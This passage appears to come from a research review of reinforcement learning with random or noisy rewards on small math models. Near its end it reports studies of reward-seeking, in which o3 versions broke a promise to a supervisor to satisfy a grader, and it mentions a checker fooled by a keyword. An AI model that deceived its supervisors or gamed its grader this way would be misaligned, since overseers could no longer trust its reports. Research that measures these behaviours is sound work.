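Mao and colleagues take the difference between the last two rows as evidence that the instruction gives the model cues about the task, which training can then act on. Scores clearly changed more with the instruction, moving up or down by 12.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 without it. It is much less clear that the instruction makes scores more likely to rise. Four runs improved with it and none without it, but that could be chance, and the average score with the instruction fell below the starting score.

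The large swings in both directions may have a simpler explanation, which does not require the instruction to activate any particular skill. The test always used the math instruction, so training with that instruction changed the model's behaviour in the same context where it was tested. Training on random strings changed the add-on matrices by a similar amount, but perhaps mainly affected how the model continues random strings. A test with a differently worded instruction could help separate the two explanations.

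The same experiment on two models from other developers gave mixed results. With random tokens and the instruction, four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than ten points, and the best reached 91.5 percent. The average rose by 6.6 points, from about 44 percent. One run of the Llama 3.1 8B base model rose from 25.5 to 64.0 percent, but three others collapsed and the model's average fell by 8.9 points. Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain even in a Llama base model, but a single training run would most likely make it worse.

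### Reachability

Mao and colleagues call the property behind these results reachability. It describes how well a model could do after further training of a specified kind. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B, the definition is

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup E[ J(A_B(θ₀)) ]

where A is a training procedure from an allowed set, A_B(θ₀) is the model it produces within the budget, and J is that model's score. E averages over the randomness of training, and "sup" picks out the best procedure in the set. The allowed set matters as much as the model. Here it contains only procedures that never use the right answers. Training with random rewards is one of them, so its average result is a lower limit on reachability.

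The definition uses averages, but the stages appear most clearly in the best runs. Measured by averages, random rewards are often a poor probe. At the four mid-training checkpoints where the average score fell, the lower limit is below the model's current score, which one could have guaranteed by not training. The paper also claims to prove that correct rewards raise scores at least as much as random ones. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the paper's inequality, which only compares random rewards with other procedures that ignore the answers.

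Their main theorem says that coin-toss rewards carry no information about correctness:

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

Here R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, H is the training so far and X is the question. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The proof compares two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Both start from the same model, so their first answers are the same. The coin flips also match, so both runs make the same update and stay identical to the end.

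This rules out the rewards having taught the model which answers were right. The model could still learn something from the prompts or from its own answers, so this does not show that it had the whole skill beforehand. Nor does it imply that random updates improve a model or leave its average score unchanged. It also applies only within a run. Mao and colleagues had used the answers earlier, when they chose the learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs on mid-training checkpoints. About 11 percent of those runs had produced gains, so the settings may suit the checkpoints at which random rewards later worked.

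Reachability is also limited as an explanation, because researchers can measure it only by training the model and looking at the result. Saying that random rewards helped because reachability was high therefore comes close to repeating the finding. Pass@k avoids this problem because researchers can measure it before training. Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random rewards on pass@k to future work.

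Readiness for random rewards may largely mean that a model has recently practised similar problems and hasn't yet settled on one way of answering them. OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training questions and a collection derived from TinyGSM, both full of word problems like those in the test. The model moved from the receptive to the autodidactic stage just after it began training on this material. Zhao and colleagues had found that if a model's pretraining included TinyGSM, reinforcement learning can quickly make it write almost only in that collection's style. However, the learning rate and the data mixture also changed in mid-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the word problems.

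Even a ready model improves only if training shifts it toward better answers. More of the OLMo 2 runs from mid-training got worse than got better, while Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B across several seeds. Readiness can explain why a large gain was possible in both models, but not why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so much more reliably.

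## What true rewards teach that random rewards do not

Correct rewards beat random ones in nearly every experiment so far, though often by less than one would expect. One explanation for the gap is that the reasoning that appears during RLVR is a style the model learned in pretraining and now uses more often, and correct rewards just bring it out more fully. A competing explanation is that the reward itself shapes the behaviour.

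If training amplifies a style, that style should look much the same under any reward, and the base model should already be able to produce it in a reasonable number of attempts. If the model learns from the reward, the results should change with what is rewarded, and the model should solve problems that the base model repeatedly fails. A model could meet one of these predictions and not the other. For example, correct rewards might select strictly for right answers, but only among solutions the base model already writes.

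### Code use under true rewards

With ground-truth rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code first jumped to about 90 percent, as it did with most other rewards, but fell to 47 percent by step 150. The table, calculated from Shao and colleagues' published MATH-500 counts, compares this run with the random-reward run at step 150.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Answers in language | Accuracy in language |
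|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 325 | 60.9 | 175 | 28.0 |
| Ground truth | 237 | 73.8 | 263 | 82.1 |
| Random | 410 | 61.7 | 90 | 80.0 |

Answers in language became more accurate in both runs, although the 90 problems in the last row may be easy ones. Answers with code became 13 points more accurate under ground-truth rewards but stayed about as accurate as before training under random rewards. With ground-truth rewards, the model also switched to language, which had become the better method, on about half of the problems where it had first used code.

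A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain the rise and fall. It splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, which depends on how the trait varies with reproductive success, and a transmission term for changes in the trait itself. In RLVR the "offspring" are future answers, and the advantage A plays the role of success. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + ηA, where η is a small step size, selection changes the average of a trait z by

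Δz̄ = η · Cov(A, z)

Let z be 1 for an answer with code and 0 otherwise. Its covariance with correctness is

q · (1 − q) · (a_code − a_language)

where q is the share of answers with code and the two a's are the accuracies. For the untrained model this is 0.65 · 0.35 · 0.329, or about +0.07, so correct rewards should favour code. At step 150 of the ground-truth run it is about −0.02, so they should now favour language. A coin toss has an expected covariance of zero with every trait. It can't respond when language overtakes code, and in the random-reward run code use peaked at 95.6 percent.

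This calculation pools all the test problems, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same training question, so at most the signs of the results are reliable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the Price equation more carefully to a model's internal features during 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. A feature's initial correlation with the reward was associated with the direction training moved it, though features differed in how far they moved and by what path.

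So the reward's content does matter for code use. Shao and colleagues also suggest that the falling share of code shows the model learning "real knowledge" from correct rewards, but the evidence for that is weaker. The untrained model already scored 72.2 percent with no chat template, so it must have been able to solve many problems that it failed with the default prompt. Some of the accuracy it gained when reasoning in language may also come from abilities it already had.

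The experiments that forbade code have a similar weakness. Ground-truth rewards still raised scores without code, so code can't fully explain their gains. But incorrect labels also still raised scores on MATH-500, and the published curves cover only about 60 steps. The gains that remain without code might come from another habit that training amplified.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads (separate attention units within each layer) contributed to the solutions of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at different points in training. Supervised training on written solutions steadily added heads that stayed active. Under GRPO, only a few new heads became active at a time, their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward, and many later became inactive. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly re-optimises pathways the model already has.

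Halving the activity of heads found early in a GSM8K run lowered the untrained model's score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent on AIME 2024 but raised it from 56 to 63 percent on MATH. The AIME drop is only three problems. If the pattern holds, it fits a mixture of the two readings, in which the reward selects heads and pretraining supplies most of the candidates. Tracing the heads in a random-reward run would show how much their appearance and disappearance depend on the reward.

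### Training on labels that are really wrong

If the content of the reward matters, training on wrong labels should hurt performance. In the original experiments, wrong labels seemed to do little harm, since the incorrect-label run finished only five points behind the ground-truth run. Zhu and Kang found that some of those labels were actually correct, and with their cleaned set the gap grew to 9.0 points on MATH-500.

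That result depends on how well the data was cleaned. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 decisions of the GPT-5 judge by hand, added its mistakes to the instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample. The last sample had no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. GPT-5 Pro, which listed the valid answers, may still have missed some, which would leave correct labels in the "wrong" set. If so, the true loss from wrong labels would be larger than 9 points.

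The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 when all were. On AIME, the average solution length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 with wrong ones. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards. With half the labels wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

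A model trained on wrong labels scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than one trained with the format reward, which only required filling in an answer box. If training only amplified a style, the wrong labels should have had no effect beyond encouraging the model to finish its answers. The wrong labels seem to have also pulled the model towards particular mistakes.

Other researchers had found noise nearly harmless partly because they studied a different kind of noise. *Checking the Checkers* sets out the arithmetic. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer gets a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a right answer doesn't. If errors depend on nothing else, the signal that remains after GRPO subtracts the group's average is proportional to

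J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Flipping 40 percent of the rewards at random gives a J of 0.2, which means that training still pushes the model towards right answers on average, but with a fifth of the normal strength. In one experiment covered by the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

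Rewards assigned by a fair coin have a J of exactly zero. Verified wrong labels give a negative J, because right answers are never rewarded (ρ⁻ = 1) and some wrong ones are. On average, these labels push the model away from correct answers, so any gain must come from something other than correctness, such as the model finishing its solutions.

An error that the model can learn to trigger is worse still. The review describes arithmetic experiments in which the checker also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. Shao and colleagues had raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores by rewarding the same word, so the effect of rewarding a habit depends heavily on whether the habit helps with the task.

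Zhu and Kang's last experiment trained much larger models to translate questions into database queries, using data with real human errors. They took 600 training examples from the public dataset BIRD and corrected 372 of them, with a second person verifying each correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Whether the labels are correct therefore matters beyond small Qwen models and mathematics. The experiment had no random-reward runs, so we don't know whether random rewards would have helped these models too.

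### Problems the base model fails in many attempts

The second prediction is about which problems a model can solve at all. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions at increasing numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. According to the summary in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), this held across algorithms, model families and types of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

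*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossing as polarisation, in which training moves the model towards always solving some problems and makes it less likely to solve others. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 5 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 percent. Pass@1 rises from 27.5 to about 45 percent. Pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to about 61 percent, because 256 attempts will usually miss a solution that turns up once in a thousand.

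The most detailed recent numbers come from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen team that studied clipping). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards on the MATH training set for 140 steps and sampled 256 answers to each test problem. The table gives pass@k in percent. The "gated" rows show results for their own method, which updates the model mainly on problems it rarely solves.

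| Test | Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Untrained | 64.5 | 88.2 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 | Gated | 75.6 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Untrained | 7.4 | 20.9 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Gated | 9.9 | 26.2 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

Ordinary GRPO reproduces the crossing. On MATH-500, the untrained model is already ahead at eight attempts and eventually solves 96 percent of the problems, so training has almost no room to increase the number it can solve. OlympiadBench leaves more room because its 675 problems are harder. On that test, training with the basic REINFORCE algorithm and the same correct rewards lowered pass@256 from 78.5 to 68.7 percent.

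Chen, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. Their argument starts from the eight rollouts that training uses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but adds almost nothing to pass@256. It also keeps concentrating the model on a few solutions, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. This is called overtraining. Averaged over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. A drop in overall pass@256 could therefore hide real gains on some problems.

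To look for such gains, they followed the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, mostly early on, while a larger number of other problems dropped out of reach. A single success could easily be luck, so they calculated how often chance would put all c successes in the later set of 256 attempts if the true success rate hadn't changed:

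C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50 percent for one success, about 3 percent for five and under 1 percent for seven. Many new successes on a problem are good evidence of a change, but a few false alarms are likely among hundreds of problems at the 3 percent level.

A model can also fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 1 percent per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 8 percent of the time. The untrained model might also have solved some of these problems with another prompt, since its scores vary so much from prompt to prompt. Training with a format or random reward might make some of them solvable too. The tracking experiment shows that training changed which problems the model could solve in practice, but not that the model learned the missing skill from the reward.

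In GRPO, a problem produces no update if all eight sampled answers are wrong, so any progress on it has to carry over from other problems. The gated method does use such groups, by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. It kept pass@256 at or above the untrained level on all four tests, but the gains were 0.4 points on MATH-500, 0.2 on MinervaMath and none on OlympiadBench. The only large gain was ten points on AIME 2025, which is three problems in a single training run. The evidence that better training preserves the range of problems a model can solve is much stronger than the evidence that it extends that range.

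Zhu and Kang, however, found that with the same base model, clean labels raised pass@k above the untrained model's at every number of attempts they tested. Wrong labels improved the score at one attempt but left it up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's with more attempts. Their training questions, learning rate, number of steps and scoring all differed from those of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who accepted a right answer in any box. That rule helped the untrained model on every test. A stricter rule makes the untrained model look less capable and makes it harder to see where it overtakes the trained one.

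Researchers still disagree about the general case. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) contrasts the finding of Yue and colleagues with work arguing that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead. According to its full title, every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. By definition, a problem's pass@k always rises with its single-attempt success rate, so the trained model can fall behind only if training lowers that rate on at least some problems.

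The RandomCalculation experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test of both predictions. Correct rewards, unlike random ones, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the untrained model's best-of-16 score. But Wu and colleagues stopped at 16 attempts, and the untrained model might have matched that result with more.

### Random rewards as a placebo

Random rewards can play a role in RLVR similar to that of a placebo in a drug trial, where doctors credit the drug only with improvement beyond what the placebo produces. If random rewards raise a model's score, a similar gain under another reward doesn't prove that the model learned from that reward.

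Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with ground-truth rewards and 21.4 with random ones. The 7.7-point difference measures what the correct rewards taught the model only if their effect adds to the effect of random rewards, and there is little reason to think it does.

Suppose the untrained model fails 100 questions. Finishing its answers properly would fix 60 of them, and better mathematics would fix 70, including 40 that either change would fix. A random reward that only teaches the model to finish fixes 60, and a correct reward that teaches both fixes 90. The difference is only 30, although better mathematics alone would have fixed 70, because the random reward also fixes the other 40.

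The score difference between true and random rewards can also overstate what true rewards teach. If a true reward strengthens a model's existing useful habit more than a random reward does, part of its extra gain comes from strengthening that habit, not from teaching something new.

The published scores show that the result is unstable. The ground-truth run led the random run by 13.2 points at step 150 but by only 7.7 at step 300. The ground-truth score hardly moved in between, so the lead shrank by almost half because the random run was catching up, not because the model had lost what it learned from true rewards. The choice of control matters just as much, since subtracting the format reward's final gain instead of the random reward's leaves 15.3 points.

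Random rewards can themselves change a model's score, so they are not an inert control. They lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 6.4 points, and some OLMo checkpoints gained while others lost. When random rewards lower a score, subtracting their effect from the gain under correct rewards attributes more improvement to the correct rewards than the model made.

A more informative trial would train a model on random rewards until its score levelled off under a good prompt, then switch to correct rewards. Any further gain would be harder to attribute to formatting or to a style the model already tended to use. Comparing which problems each run solves over many attempts would help more than comparing the runs' average scores.

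### Larger models and their graders

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained for a few hundred steps on one kind of task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model, one training set and one run per method. Companies train frontier models with far more computing power and on many kinds of tasks. Longer and more varied training gives the reward more chance to shape behaviour, so the share of a gain that random rewards can reproduce in Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence about such runs.

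Researchers have also studied whether larger training runs lead a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed.

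They then gave the copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also generally increased during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the late version was not simply more obedient to documents in general.

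In both the o3 study and the Qwen experiments, training on automatic checks changed more than the skill the developers wanted to improve, but the resulting behaviour was very different. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. A model can write more Python after random rewards without any idea of a grader, and random rewards reflect no preference that it could learn. Even a model that improves under correct rewards need not be reward-seeking. None of the Qwen studies tested for reward-seeking, and the o3 study had no random-reward run as a control.

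Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on 3 December 2026, offers a common framework for both kinds of change. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, whether the trait is a coding habit or a willingness to deceive. The method could in principle separate the habits a reward selects from those that spread for other reasons, and the dispute over random rewards has lacked a way to do this. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, reward-seeking is unlikely to appear in a few hundred steps of training on math problems.

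In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on an open model, applying the same method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in both training and size, so the failure doesn't show which difference matters.
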